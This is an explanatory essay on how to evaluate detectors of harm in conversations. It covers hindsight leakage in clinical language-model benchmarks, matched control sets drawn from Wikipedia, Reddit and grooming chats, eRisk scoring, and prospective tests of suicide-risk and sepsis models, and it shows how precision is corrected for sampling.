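Language models now take similar tests, in which they read about a patient and name the illness. Benchmark builders usually take the patient's story from a discharge summary, which a doctor writes after the diagnosis is known. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, November 2026) presents HINDAUDIT, an audit of this practice.

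One study gave four language models three descriptions of each of 1,053 emergency patients and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The first description used information available at arrival, such as the patient's main complaint, vital signs and earlier illnesses. The second was a summary that a language model had written from the full record, in the style of an existing benchmark. The third was the history section of the discharge summary.

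| Description of the patient | Correct diagnoses | Correct after deleting diagnosis terms |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival-time record | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered all the scores by a few points but barely changed the gaps between them. Zhu and colleagues give an invented example that shows why. A 68-year-old woman arrives complaining of weakness, and a nurse records a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The later summary describes two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for a painful knee. It never names a stomach or bowel haemorrhage, but a reader with some medical knowledge will think of one at once.

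Hiding the names of diagnoses can even create a new clue. When the researchers replaced diagnosis terms in the summaries with a placeholder, a simple text classifier improved from 49.1% to 52.5%. The number and position of the placeholders probably showed how often the original text had named the diagnosis, which varies between illnesses. Deleting the terms did not have this effect. An evaluator who blacks out every mention of suicide in a chat log could make the same mistake, because a large number of redactions would itself suggest risk.

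Benchmark builders had worried more about another possible leak. If a model orders a test that the patient never had, a second language model often invents the result, and its prompt may include the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues found that including the diagnosis made the invented laboratory results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing. They audited only laboratory results, and a written report on an invented scan might reveal more.

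Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the gaps in the table are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Their arrival-time record leaves out what the patient tells the emergency doctor, because the database contains no notes of that conversation. The woman might have mentioned the black stools within minutes. If so, the summary would contain something a doctor could have known at the time, and part of its advantage over the arrival-time record would be legitimate. Separating the effect of hindsight from that of the missing conversation would require notes written at admission.

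The size of the effect is also uncertain. The original analysis found gaps of 14.2 and 19.8 points, while a repeat on 1,091 other patients, with success criteria fixed in advance, found gaps of 11.1 and 18.1. All four models were freely available ones from 2024. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger and might extract more from a sparse record.

The person who writes a test item can also help a model by choosing the relevant facts. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) compared two ways for GPT-5.5 to gather evidence in 181 cases. When the model had to request information step by step, it diagnosed 33.1% of cases correctly after three requests. In the other method, the model first read the whole case, without being told the diagnosis, and picked the three most useful facts. A fresh run of the model given those facts diagnosed 73.5% of cases correctly.

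Some of the step-by-step requests produced nothing new, but hindsight still led by 63.0% to 33.1% when Ling gave both methods the same number of facts. The study included only cases that the model could diagnose from the complete file. This favours hindsight, because the file was certain to contain the facts needed for a correct answer. A risk detector usually reads messages as they arrive and doesn't ask questions, so the result is most relevant to excerpts. A short passage that someone picked after reading a whole log may be far easier to judge than the log was, even if that person did not know the outcome.

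For test sets built from chat logs, removing the obvious giveaways is therefore not enough. An evaluator can delete the date of death, the word "suicide" and every later message, but a summary may still emphasize loneliness and leave out the holiday plans. Giving the detector the original messages up to the index time avoids that problem. If the evaluator has to use summaries, someone who doesn't know what happened next should write them from those messages alone. HINDAUDIT also recommends reporting a score from arrival-time information beside the main one, which would work for chat logs too. A large gap between the two scores would be a sign that the main one might depend on hindsight.

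### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

Zhu and colleagues also tested six models that could order examinations before making a diagnosis. The benchmark-style summaries raised the models' average score from 30.7% to 37.9% but barely changed their ranking. Only one of the 15 pairs swapped places, and those two models had similar scores with either description. A test that inflates scores can still show which model is better if it inflates them all by about the same amount.

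In the childbirth experiment, a developer relying on the backward test would have chosen the wrong model. Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network and logistic regression, a much simpler method, on records from three months before the birth. The neural network did better when tested on records from that same point, but worse when tested on records from January.

The difference may come from how the models learned. None of the six diagnostic models had learned from the benchmark's summaries, so none had a special advantage from the clues in them. The childbirth models had learned from the biased data, and the more flexible one may have learned its quirks more thoroughly. If this explanation is right, an incident-built set is safer for comparing detectors trained on other material than for comparing detectors tuned on the set itself. But two experiments in different fields are weak evidence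 for a general rule, and four of the six diagnostic models came from the same family.

Even from a correct ranking of detectors, a company cannot work out how many needless alerts each one would send. The best detector on the list may still be too inaccurate to use for alerting parents.

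## Conversations that turned hostile, paired with ones that did not

To measure how often a detector raises false alarms, an evaluator needs harmless conversations that resemble the harmful ones. Since 2018, researchers who study online arguments have built datasets that pair discussions ending in a personal attack with similar ones that stayed civil. Personal attacks are much less serious than suicides, but they are common enough to supply thousands of cases, and anyone can check the outcome because the attacks happen in the conversation itself.

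### Two discussions from the same page

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) asked in *Conversations Gone Awry* whether the opening of a discussion shows that it will end badly. They used Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to an article. Only about 1% of comments there are antisocial, so the researchers used a toxicity classifier to find conversations that began politely and later turned hostile. They kept the 14% of these candidates that all three crowdworkers judged to end in a personal attack. In a separate task, crowdworkers checked that the earlier comments were civil.

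The researchers then paired each hostile conversation with a civil one from the same talk page. If several pairs were possible, they kept the one whose conversations were closest in time, and discarded any conversation without a match. The final set had 1,270 conversations (635 pairs) from 582 pages.

Without pairing, a model could do well by recognising the topic alone, because people discussing politics or religion are more likely to insult each other. Suppose 60% of hostile conversations and 10% of civil ones were about politics. Given one random conversation of each kind, a model that checked only for politics, and guessed when both or neither were about it, would pick the hostile one 75% of the time. If both conversations came from the same talk page, the same model would be right about half the time.

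Models and people had to predict which conversation in each pair ended in an attack, using only the first comment and the reply to it.

| Basis for the prediction | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Editors' experience and anonymity | 51.2% |
| Individual words | 56.7% |
| Toxicity score | 60.5% |
| Politeness and type of opening | 61.6% |
| Politeness, type of opening and toxicity score | 64.9% |
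| People (majority of three) | 72.0% |

Direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" were more common at the start of conversations that turned hostile. Greetings, thanks and cautious phrases such as "I don't think" were more common at the start of those that did not. People's accuracy at telling the two apart was measured on only 100 pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 80%.

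A model given only the number of words did no better than chance, and neither did one given only how experienced the editors were. If either had done well, the pairs would have differed in something besides how people spoke to each other. An evaluator with a set of chatbot conversations could check for such differences by training a model on only dates or message counts.

Pairing each attack in the set with a civil conversation from the same page makes the comparison fair, but it does not correct for how the researchers found the attacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed subtle attacks, because the toxicity classifier had to flag an attack before a crowdworker could confirm it.

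### Forecasting after every comment

A moderator who wants to prevent an attack has to keep watching after the first reply, without knowing when the discussion will end. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, therefore built a model that re-estimates the risk of an attack after every comment and raises an alarm when the risk passes a threshold. An alarm counts as correct only if it comes before an attack, and even one alarm in a conversation that stays civil counts as a false positive.

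They expanded the Wikipedia set to 4,188 conversations and matched the pairs on length as well as page. Length matters more in this version of the task because the model can raise a false alarm at each new comment. If the civil conversations had been shorter, the model would have had fewer chances to raise one and would have looked better than it was.

The model classified 66.5% of the Wikipedia conversations correctly. It flagged 77.1% of those that ended in an attack, but also 44.1% of the civil ones. On average, its warning came three comments before the attack, and more than half of the warnings came at least three hours before.

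Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built another dataset from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They counted a conversation as hostile if a moderator had removed a comment for being rude or hostile. Moderators made these decisions while running the forum, but they miss some rude comments, so some conversations labeled civil may contain insults.

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) extended the Reddit set to 19,578 conversations and tested 13 models under the same rules. Earlier studies had been hard to compare, partly because some assumed that a conversation's length was known in advance. Gemma2 9B, a fairly small language model from Google, was the most accurate on both sets, with 71.0% on Reddit and 69.2% on Wikipedia. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) has since applied the task to GitHub discussions.

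The models tended to overestimate the risk that a conversation would turn hostile. The best alarm threshold was above 50% in 28 of 30 training runs, and averaged 65%. Developers train the models on each conversation as it stood just before the final comment, but test them on forecasts made after every comment. Tran and colleagues suggest that the models therefore learn too little from heated moments that later pass. The childbirth model built backwards from the birth had a related problem.

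General-purpose language models can also overestimate the risk. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o predicted an attack in 73.6% of conversations, although only half ended in one. Even if it caught every attack, it wrongly flagged at least 47% of the civil conversations.

Half the conversations in each of these sets turn hostile, which Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil recognise is far from normal. If 1 in 100 conversations ended in an attack, and Gemma2 made errors at the same rates as in the Reddit test, only about 2.2% of its alarms would be correct. A moderator would need a much stricter threshold and would miss more attacks as a result.

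### Alarms that a model withdraws

Under the usual scoring, a model that raises an alarm and then changes its mind gets no credit. Tran and colleagues introduced a measure called forecast recovery, which looks at conversations where the model raised an alarm but had withdrawn it by its last forecast:

forecast recovery = (withdrawals before a civil ending − withdrawals before an attack) / all conversations

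Gemma2's forecast recovery was +1.8 percentage points, because it withdrew alarms correctly in 8.4% of conversations and wrongly in 6.6%. Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, had a forecast recovery of +2.9 points. Adding forecast recovery to ordinary accuracy gives the accuracy of a model's last forecast, which was 73.6% for Mistral and 72.8% for Gemma2, although Gemma2 was slightly ahead on ordinary accuracy.

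Forecast recovery also reveals a weakness that barely affects accuracy. When Gemma2 was given only the latest comment instead of the whole conversation, its accuracy fell by just 2.3 points, but its forecast recovery dropped from +1.8 to −4.7. Without the earlier comments, it often withdrew alarms shortly before an attack.

Whether a withdrawn alarm should count as a mistake depends on what the alarm triggers. A chatbot company can remove a helpline banner with little harm when a conversation calms down, but it cannot take back a call to the police. When an alarm would trigger such a call, an evaluation should score the first alarm, even if it is later withdrawn.

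Waiting can prevent some false alarms. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers read Reddit conversations one comment at a time and decide after each whether to raise an alarm. In the second round, the volunteers flagged 15.6% of the civil conversations, while Gemma2 flagged 36.2% of those in the same sample. The volunteers often raised alarms at moments that the model rated as less tense, but held back when they expected people to calm down, so they weren't simply more cautious than the model.

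Kim and colleagues gave the model a similar way to delay alarms. Before the model raises an alarm, a language model writes ten possible next replies. If more than seven of them would bring the risk back below the threshold, the model delays the alarm.

| Reddit conversations | Accuracy | Hostile ones caught | Civil ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 model, retested | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemma2 | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% |
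| Gemma2 with waiting | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Volunteers, second round | 70.0% | 55.6% | 15.6% |

Waiting reduced false alarms but also missed more attacks, as a stricter threshold would. To compare the two, Kim and colleagues used the test answers to choose a threshold that flagged the same share of civil conversations, 26.7%. That threshold caught 66.8% of the hostile conversations, only 1.6 points fewer than waiting did. The volunteers' row is much less certain than the others because it rests on 45 hostile and 45 civil readings. The models are small by late-2026 standards, and larger ones may do better.

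People scored 72% in the 2018 study, higher than any of these results, but they were choosing the more dangerous of two conversations, which is easier than judging one alone. If readers' impressions of risk follow bell curves, 72% on pairs corresponds to about 66% on single conversations.

### Grooming chats and ordinary chats from different places

The most widely used data for detecting online grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, are not paired this way. They come from PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012*, a competition to find the predators in a large collection of chat logs. *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, which describes one entry, reports 142 predators among 97,671 users in the training data, or 0.15%.

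The organisers rightly made predators rare, as they are in real chats. But Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) explain in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* that all the grooming chats came from the Perverted Justice Foundation, whose adult volunteers posed as children in chat rooms. The ordinary chats came from IRC, an old system of public chat channels, and Omegle, a site that connected strangers at random. A classifier could therefore score well partly by learning to tell the sources apart, rather than by recognising grooming.

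The organisers did include some difficult harmless cases, sexual conversations between consenting adults, to stop a classifier from treating all sexual language as grooming. But *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (2025) points out that the harmless examples come from strangers rather than friends, relatives or partners. A detector that does well on them could still wrongly flag an affectionate message from a grandparent.

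The harmful chats are also unrepresentative when they involve decoys, because a volunteer trying to catch a predator behaves differently from a child. Decoy chats lack some of the forceful persuasion and extortion found in real cases. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) found that models performed differently on chats with real victims, police officers and decoys, partly because the amount of coded language varied.

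Vogt and colleagues wanted to know how early a detector could raise an alarm, but PAN had cut its chats into short, unordered segments. So they combined 497 complete grooming chats from another collection with PAN's harmless segments. Their best system typically raised an alarm after 18 messages, in chats that averaged about 2,000. Measured on segments, its precision was 0.82 and its sensitivity was 0.96.

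Those figures imply that the system flagged roughly 2.6% of the harmless segments. A long, harmless chat might contain 50 segments of that length. If errors were independent, the system would wrongly flag about 73% of such chats at some point. Vogt and colleagues could not measure the true share because they had no complete harmless chats. They say their models are not ready for real use.

### A penalty for late detection

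eRisk, a series of competitions on detecting risks such as depression from people's online posts, includes the delay in the score. In 2017 the organisers released each user's posts in weekly batches, oldest first, and entrants could not take back a decision. In the 2026 task, as *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026) explains, a system reads one discussion thread per round and may keep waiting, but an alert is still final.

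The main measure is the early risk detection error, or ERDE, which is the average cost per user. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives the costs for the first competition:

| User | System raises an alert | System raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)) | 1 |
| Not depressed | 0.13 | 0 |

Here k is the number of posts the system had read when it raised the alert, and o is a deadline, usually 5 or 50. With a deadline of 50, the penalty for a correct alert is less than 0.01 after 45 posts, 0.5 after 50 and more than 0.99 after 55. ERDE therefore scores an alert after 5 posts almost the same as one after 40, but scores one after 60 as a complete miss.

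The penalty for a false alarm is also questionable. The organisers set it to the share of test users who were depressed, 52 out of 401, so it reflects the make-up of the test set rather than the harm of a needless alert. A system that immediately flagged everyone would have an ERDE of about 0.113, which is better than the 0.130 for a system that flagged no one. Under these penalties, an alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of depression is above roughly 1 in 9. That threshold might suit an offer of support, but nobody should use it to decide when to call a parent.

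A suitable deadline is just as hard to choose. Vogt and colleagues used a related measure whose penalty for lateness conventionally reaches half its maximum at the median chat length. For their grooming chats, that would have been 1,055 messages, which they thought far too late. They chose 90 messages instead, the median point by which about 20 grooming messages had appeared. This point varied so much between chats that they would have preferred a separate deadline for each.

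eRisk's users are not matched on how much they write. In the 2026 data, depressed users had written about 2.6 times as much as the others at every round, so a system could gain an advantage just by counting words. If the difference came from how the organisers found the two groups, the advantage would disappear in real use. If depressed people on these forums really do write more, the word count is a legitimate signal.

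MentalRiskES, a similar competition in Spanish, used a comparison group closer to the positive cases in its 2025 gambling task. Even the "negative" users were already at some risk, according to *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025). Entrants had to recognise when someone crossed a critical threshold, not merely whether they had a gambling problem. Most did badly on the early-detection measures, and the paper suggests this harder question may be part of the reason.

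### A matched set for chatbot conversations

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published data set or proposal that pairs chatbot conversations before a serious harm with similar harmless ones, although companies may have private ones. In the nearest work, Akpinar and colleagues compare DelusionEval with ordinary chats, but the two differ in kind, much as PAN's two sources do. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues simulated only cases of harm. Serdar and Mertayak's mirror scenarios are the closest idea, but they concern workplace software agents.

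A chatbot company could build a set of these pairs from its stored conversations. It would have to decide how closely each harmless conversation should resemble the harmful one it is paired with. Making the two more alike can remove misleading clues about which one turned harmful, but it can also remove real ones.

| Match on | Misleading result this prevents | Real signal this may hide |
|---|---|---|
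| Topic | Separating despair from recipes looks like detecting danger | Some topics may be more dangerous than others |
| Length so far | Harmful conversations get more chances to trigger a flag | Very heavy use may be a warning sign |
| User history | The detector learns to tell regular users from new ones | A sudden change in someone's habits |
| Expressed distress | The detector finds everyone who is sad | Open distress is often the clearest warning |

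Matching on user history might mean choosing people who joined in the same month and had used the chatbot about as often until a few weeks before the conversations, so that a recent change in their habits stays visible. The conversations should also be in the same language and come from the same version of the chatbot, since differences in either would tell an evaluator little about danger.

Each harmless conversation also needs an index time. The company could list every user active on the first day of each month and use that day as the index time for all of them, which avoids counting back from the harm. For each user who came to harm in the next 30 days, it could pick matched controls from the others on the same list. The detector would read only messages sent up to the index day.

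A user who was harmed in June could still serve as a control for January. Excluding that user because of what happened in June would make January's controls look safer than they were. The company should also try to find out what happened to the controls, because a suicide happens outside the conversation, unlike an insult on Wikipedia. Some controls who seem to have been fine may have died without the company knowing, and this is more likely among those chosen because they expressed severe distress.

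Matching too closely can make a useful detector look worthless. Suppose 60% of people who later come to harm say that they want to die, compared with 2% of other users, and a detector flags everyone who says this. With randomly chosen controls, it has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%. If the evaluator matches every control on whether the person said this, 60% of the controls will have said it too. The detector will then flag the same share of both groups and appear unable to distinguish them.

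The second result shows only whether the detector can tell who is in danger among people who say the same things. It is the wrong result for deciding whether to use the detector at all. The dementia model's developers created the same problem when they matched patients on age. An evaluator can answer both questions by using one set of closely matched controls and another drawn at random from all users.

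Strict filtering can also remove the harmless cases that are hardest to classify. The Wikipedia set excludes conversations with any rude comment before the end. Kim and colleagues therefore consider it less natural than the Reddit set and unlikely to include arguments that cooled down. If a company excluded every conversation that mentioned suicide from its harmless set, it would lose the conversations in which people talked about suicide and then recovered. Those conversations probably cause many of a detector's false alarms.

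Each extra requirement also makes it harder to find a match for a harmful conversation. A company that discards harmful conversations without a close match may lose the most unusual cases, and the detector's score will then not measure how well it handles them.

Running a detector on many controls doesn't have to take much computation. On ordinary chats, Akpinar and colleagues' two-stage design made 97.1% fewer language model calls than checking every reply with the model would.

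### Counting each control for the users it represents

Even a well-matched set has far too few harmless conversations, so a detector's precision on it has to be corrected. In an invented example, a company has 200 harmful conversations and 2,000,000 harmless ones. It keeps all 200 harmful conversations and draws 2,000 harmless ones at random as controls. The detector flags 120 of the harmful conversations and 40 of the controls.

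Precision seems to be 120 / 160, or 75%. But the company drew only 1 in every 1,000 harmless conversations, so each control stands for 1,000 of them. The 40 flagged controls represent about 40,000 false alarms:

precision = 120 / (120 + 40 × 1,000) = about 0.3%

The sensitivity of 60% and the false positive rate of 2% need no correction, because the company kept every harmful conversation and drew the controls at random. The corrected precision is still an estimate. With only 40 flagged controls, sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 0.2% and 0.4%.

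Even if the detector flagged none of the 2,000 controls, giving it an apparent precision of 100%, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.15%. At that rate, it would raise 3,000 false alarms and its precision would be about 4%.

When the company matches controls instead of drawing them at random, each matched group needs its own weight. Suppose half of the 200 harmful conversations contain open distress, and the company picks ten controls for each conversation, matched on distress. It gets 1,000 controls with distress and 1,000 without, although distress is rare among harmless conversations. The weight for each group is the number of harmless conversations in it divided by the number of controls drawn from it.

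| Invented example | Harmless conversations | Controls drawn | Weight | Controls flagged | False alarms they represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open distress | 40,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 500 | 20,000 |
| No open distress | 1,960,000 | 1,000 | 1,960 | 10 | 19,600 |

If the detector again flags 120 harmful conversations, its precision is 120 / 39,720, or about 0.3%, as before. Using the old weight of 1,000 for every control would give 0.02%, and using no weights would give 19%. The company can calculate the right weights only if it records how many harmless conversations each group contained before it picked the controls.

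Almost half of the estimated false alarms now depend on ten flagged conversations. If five or fifteen had been flagged by chance instead, the estimated total would have changed by nearly 10,000. The company would get a steadier estimate by sampling more control conversations that show no open distress, even though these look the least worth checking.

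## Suicide risk models tested on the future, and the same test for chatbots

Even with well-chosen controls and correct weights, an evaluator using stored conversations usually starts with a list of known outcomes. In a prospective evaluation, the detector scores each case before anyone knows how it will end, so the outcome cannot affect which cases enter the test or where each passage stops. Researchers who predict suicide from medical records have run a few prospective evaluations.

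### Looking back and looking forward

After a suicide, people often find that the person had recently seen someone who might have helped. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 77% for the share who had been to primary care in the year before they died. That makes primary care a sensible place to offer help, but a visit is a weak warning sign because so many other people go too. If 70% of other adults also went in a given year, a visit would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A known mental health condition would be a clearer sign, but *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues) reports that fewer than half of the people who die by suicide in the US had one.

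Predicting suicidal thoughts and behaviors is much harder than explaining them afterward. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) combined 365 studies, spanning 50 years, on predicting suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths over time. Across 3,428 results, prediction was only slightly better than chance. No broad category of risk factor did much better than the rest, and later studies were no more accurate than early ones.

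Those studies rarely combined several risk factors, and on average they lasted nearly ten years. The review does not rule out useful signs in a person's last days, because a fact recorded years before a death is very different from a message sent the night before. It recommends using machine learning, which can combine many weak signs.

Models that do this rank patients fairly well, but most of the people they flag do not die by suicide. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but most also had a precision of 1% or less for suicide deaths.

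*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes a large American model. The 5% of mental health visits it scored highest accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths. Someone investigating those deaths could truthfully report that the model had put almost half of them in its top group. But only 0.26% of the patients in that group, about 1 in 385, died by suicide within 90 days.

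How researchers choose their cases also affects how many suicidal people a model seems to identify. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies and separated studies that began with known cases from studies that followed a whole group of patients.

| Models predicting hospital-treated self-harm | Case-control studies | Cohort studies |
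|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 46% |
| False positive rate | 9% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 9.2 | 9.4 |

A developer who trusted the case-control figures would expect a model to miss about one case in five, but the cohort figures suggest it would miss more than half. The diagnostic odds ratio is about 46 for the case-control studies and 16 for the cohort studies, a 2.8-fold difference that is close to the threefold inflation Lijmer and colleagues found for medical tests in general. The two groups of studies also covered different models and patients, so study design may not explain the whole difference. A flag raised the odds of self-harm by about the same factor in both groups, so the case-control studies mainly exaggerated how many cases the models would catch.

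Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They would rather give everyone treated in hospital for self-harm a proper assessment and good aftercare. They rated only 3 of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias, and the cohort studies were retrospective. Even the lower figures may therefore not match how the models would perform in live hospital use.

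### A model that ran silently in a hospital

Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, ran a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for 296 days without letting it alert anyone. Whenever an adult registered for an inpatient stay, an emergency visit or outpatient surgery, the model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. It used diagnoses, medicines and earlier visits from up to five years of the patient's records, along with basic personal details and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood. The researchers later checked the records behind any attempts that the hospital had coded.

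In live use, the model made 115,905 predictions about 77,973 patients, and the hospital recorded 129 suicide attempts by 85 people. Its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.90 in development on a set of 3,250 people who had attempted suicide and 12,695 adults who never had.

A patient in the highest-risk group was still unlikely to attempt suicide soon. An attempt followed 1 in 271 of the predictions that placed a patient in this group, a precision of about 0.4%. Recorded suicidal thoughts, which are more common, followed 1 in 23.

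The researchers did not give a single sensitivity, but their published counts are enough to calculate one for the top tenth of scores. The counts cover about 97,000 of the predictions, split by whether staff routinely asked every patient about suicide.

| | No routine screening | Routine screening |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 65,398 | 31,552 |
| Followed by an attempt | 58 | 45 |
| Of these, in the top tenth of scores | 29 (50%) | 7 (16%) |
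| Flags per attempt in the top tenth | 225 | 451 |

Where staff did not screen everyone, flagging the tenth of patients the model rated at highest risk would have caught half of the attempts. With 58 cases, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, and somewhat more because some people made several attempts. Where staff screened everyone, the model did little better than choosing a tenth of the patients at random.

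Screening may have caused part of that difference. If staff identified people in danger and helped them, they prevented some attempts, and the model's correct warnings about those people would look like false alarms. But the model was also worse at ranking patients by risk in the emergency department (AUC 0.70) and barely better than chance in psychiatric care (0.54), where many patients have the same risk factors. It isn't possible to tell from the counts how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

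Walsh and colleagues consider 271 flags per attempt feasible, and compare it with 418 for cholesterol screening when doctors introduced it. The comparison is too generous because 418 is the number of people doctors had to screen to prevent one cardiac death, while 271 is the number of flags for each attempt that happened. If responding to the flags prevented 17% of attempts, the comparable figure would be about 1,600 flags per attempt prevented.

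The model may be more useful for identifying people at very low risk. Where there was no routine screening, suicide attempts followed only 2 of the 23,589 lowest scores. The researchers estimate that skipping in-person screening for the lowest group would free 50 hours of staff time a month.

A longer follow-up also makes the flags look better. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* combined in-person screening with scores that the silent model had already produced. For self-harm within 180 days, Spittal and colleagues list its sensitivity as 58.6% and its precision as 4.8%, or about one correct flag in 21.

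### What happened when the alerts were switched on

The Vanderbilt team later tested the alerts in neurology clinics. This time they fixed the threshold in advance, at a predicted risk of 2%, and randomly assigned 596 visits by patients above it to one of two alert designs. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits when a pop-up interrupted them, and in 4% when the alert was only an icon on the patient's page.

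The average predicted risk in the trial was about 3.4%. If those scores were literal probabilities, around 19 patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days. At the rate recorded without routine screening in the top tenth of the silent test, two or three would have. Walsh and colleagues recorded no attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions.

The comparison group makes it hard to credit the alerts for the absence of recorded attempts, because clinicians who saw only the icon hardly ever acted on it and their patients had no recorded attempts either. At the silent test's rate, about 7% of trials this size would have no attempts by chance. The neurology patients may also have been at lower risk, or may have gone to other hospitals. A company that switched on its alerts without a comparison group might credit them if it then saw no harm.

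Researchers still test most suicide models on old records. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model*, applied a tool developed in Sweden to people who came to an English hospital after self-harm between 2000 and 2018. This is a reasonable compromise when deaths are rare, because researchers don't have to wait years for enough of them. The tool is still tested on patients who weren't used to develop it, and the starting point for each prediction is a hospital visit, which staff can recognise when it happens.

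### A sepsis alarm tested by outsiders

An outside test can also find much worse performance than a developer's own test. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers at a hospital that used the model found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

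According to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. About 12% of the alerts were correct. An alert therefore only about doubled the odds of sepsis (a likelihood ratio of about 2).

Much of the gap came from timing. Epic defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team left out scores from patients whose alert came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its onset.

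A chatbot company could make the same mistake by training a detector on conversations that its moderators had escalated. The detector might learn to recognise what moderators already notice and score well on a test built from their decisions. Both the training data and the test would leave out the people the moderators overlooked.

### When one correct flag in a hundred is enough

How precise a detector needs to be depends on what a flag leads to, as with police referrals. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* makes this argument about suicide, which is so rare that any model will have low precision.

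Ross and colleagues tried to find the point at which flagging a patient for suicide risk becomes worthwhile in US primary care. They compared two interventions. They assumed that safety planning and follow-up phone calls would reduce suicide attempts by 17%, and that a course of cognitive behavioural therapy would reduce them by 53%.

| Response to a flag | Yearly health care cost per person | Precision needed for attempts | Precision needed for deaths |
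|---|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and phone calls | $96 | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 1.7% | 0.2% |

These thresholds assume that society will pay up to $150,000 for an extra year of life in good health. They also apply to attempts and deaths within a year, so the 30-day precision of 0.4% in the Vanderbilt test does not necessarily mean that the model falls short of them.

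The calculation depends on people accepting the help. Ross and colleagues took their 99.4% acceptance rate for the phone calls from a trial in military personnel who had already had suicidal thoughts or made an attempt. Someone who gets a call because of a computer's score may be less receptive. Ross and colleagues checked the effect of lower acceptance, but their listed inputs don't include any harm from being wrongly flagged. That omission hardly matters for a friendly phone call, but it could reverse the result for an unwanted hospital admission or a visit from the police.

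Showing a helpline number imposes even less of a burden. Common Sense Media (2026) found that when its testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude displayed crisis resources, including a way to call or text the US helpline 988 directly. This hardly requires predicting who is at risk, since it can be reasonable to offer a number to anyone who mentions wanting to die, much as Spittal and colleagues would offer good care to every patient after self-harm. But people who see the same banner every day may stop reading it, and a writer working on a sad novel may find it insulting.

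### What OpenAI measured in live conversations

Chatbot companies have published estimates of how often users show signs of distress, but this is only the first step in a prospective test. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates, based on live traffic, were that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these rates amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, respectively.

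To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and looked for these signs in real use. It also found explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. The company warns that its figures may change substantially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect.

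A simple correction shows why. If a detector flags some share of users, the true share with the sign is:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the detector flags 0.15% of users and has a sensitivity of 80%. The true share would be about 0.125% if the false positive rate were 0.05%, but only half that if the rate were 0.1%. OpenAI's post doesn't include its detector's error rates, so outsiders cannot make this correction.

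The estimates also put a rough ceiling on precision. Suppose ChatGPT's users worldwide die by suicide at the rate Spittal and colleagues use for the general population, 1 in 10,000 a year, though the two groups may differ. About 1,540 of the 800 million users would then die by suicide each week. Even if all of them had shown explicit signs in their final week, only about 1 in 780 of the users with such signs would die that week. The other 779 may well need support, but an alert that treated death as imminent would nearly always be wrong.

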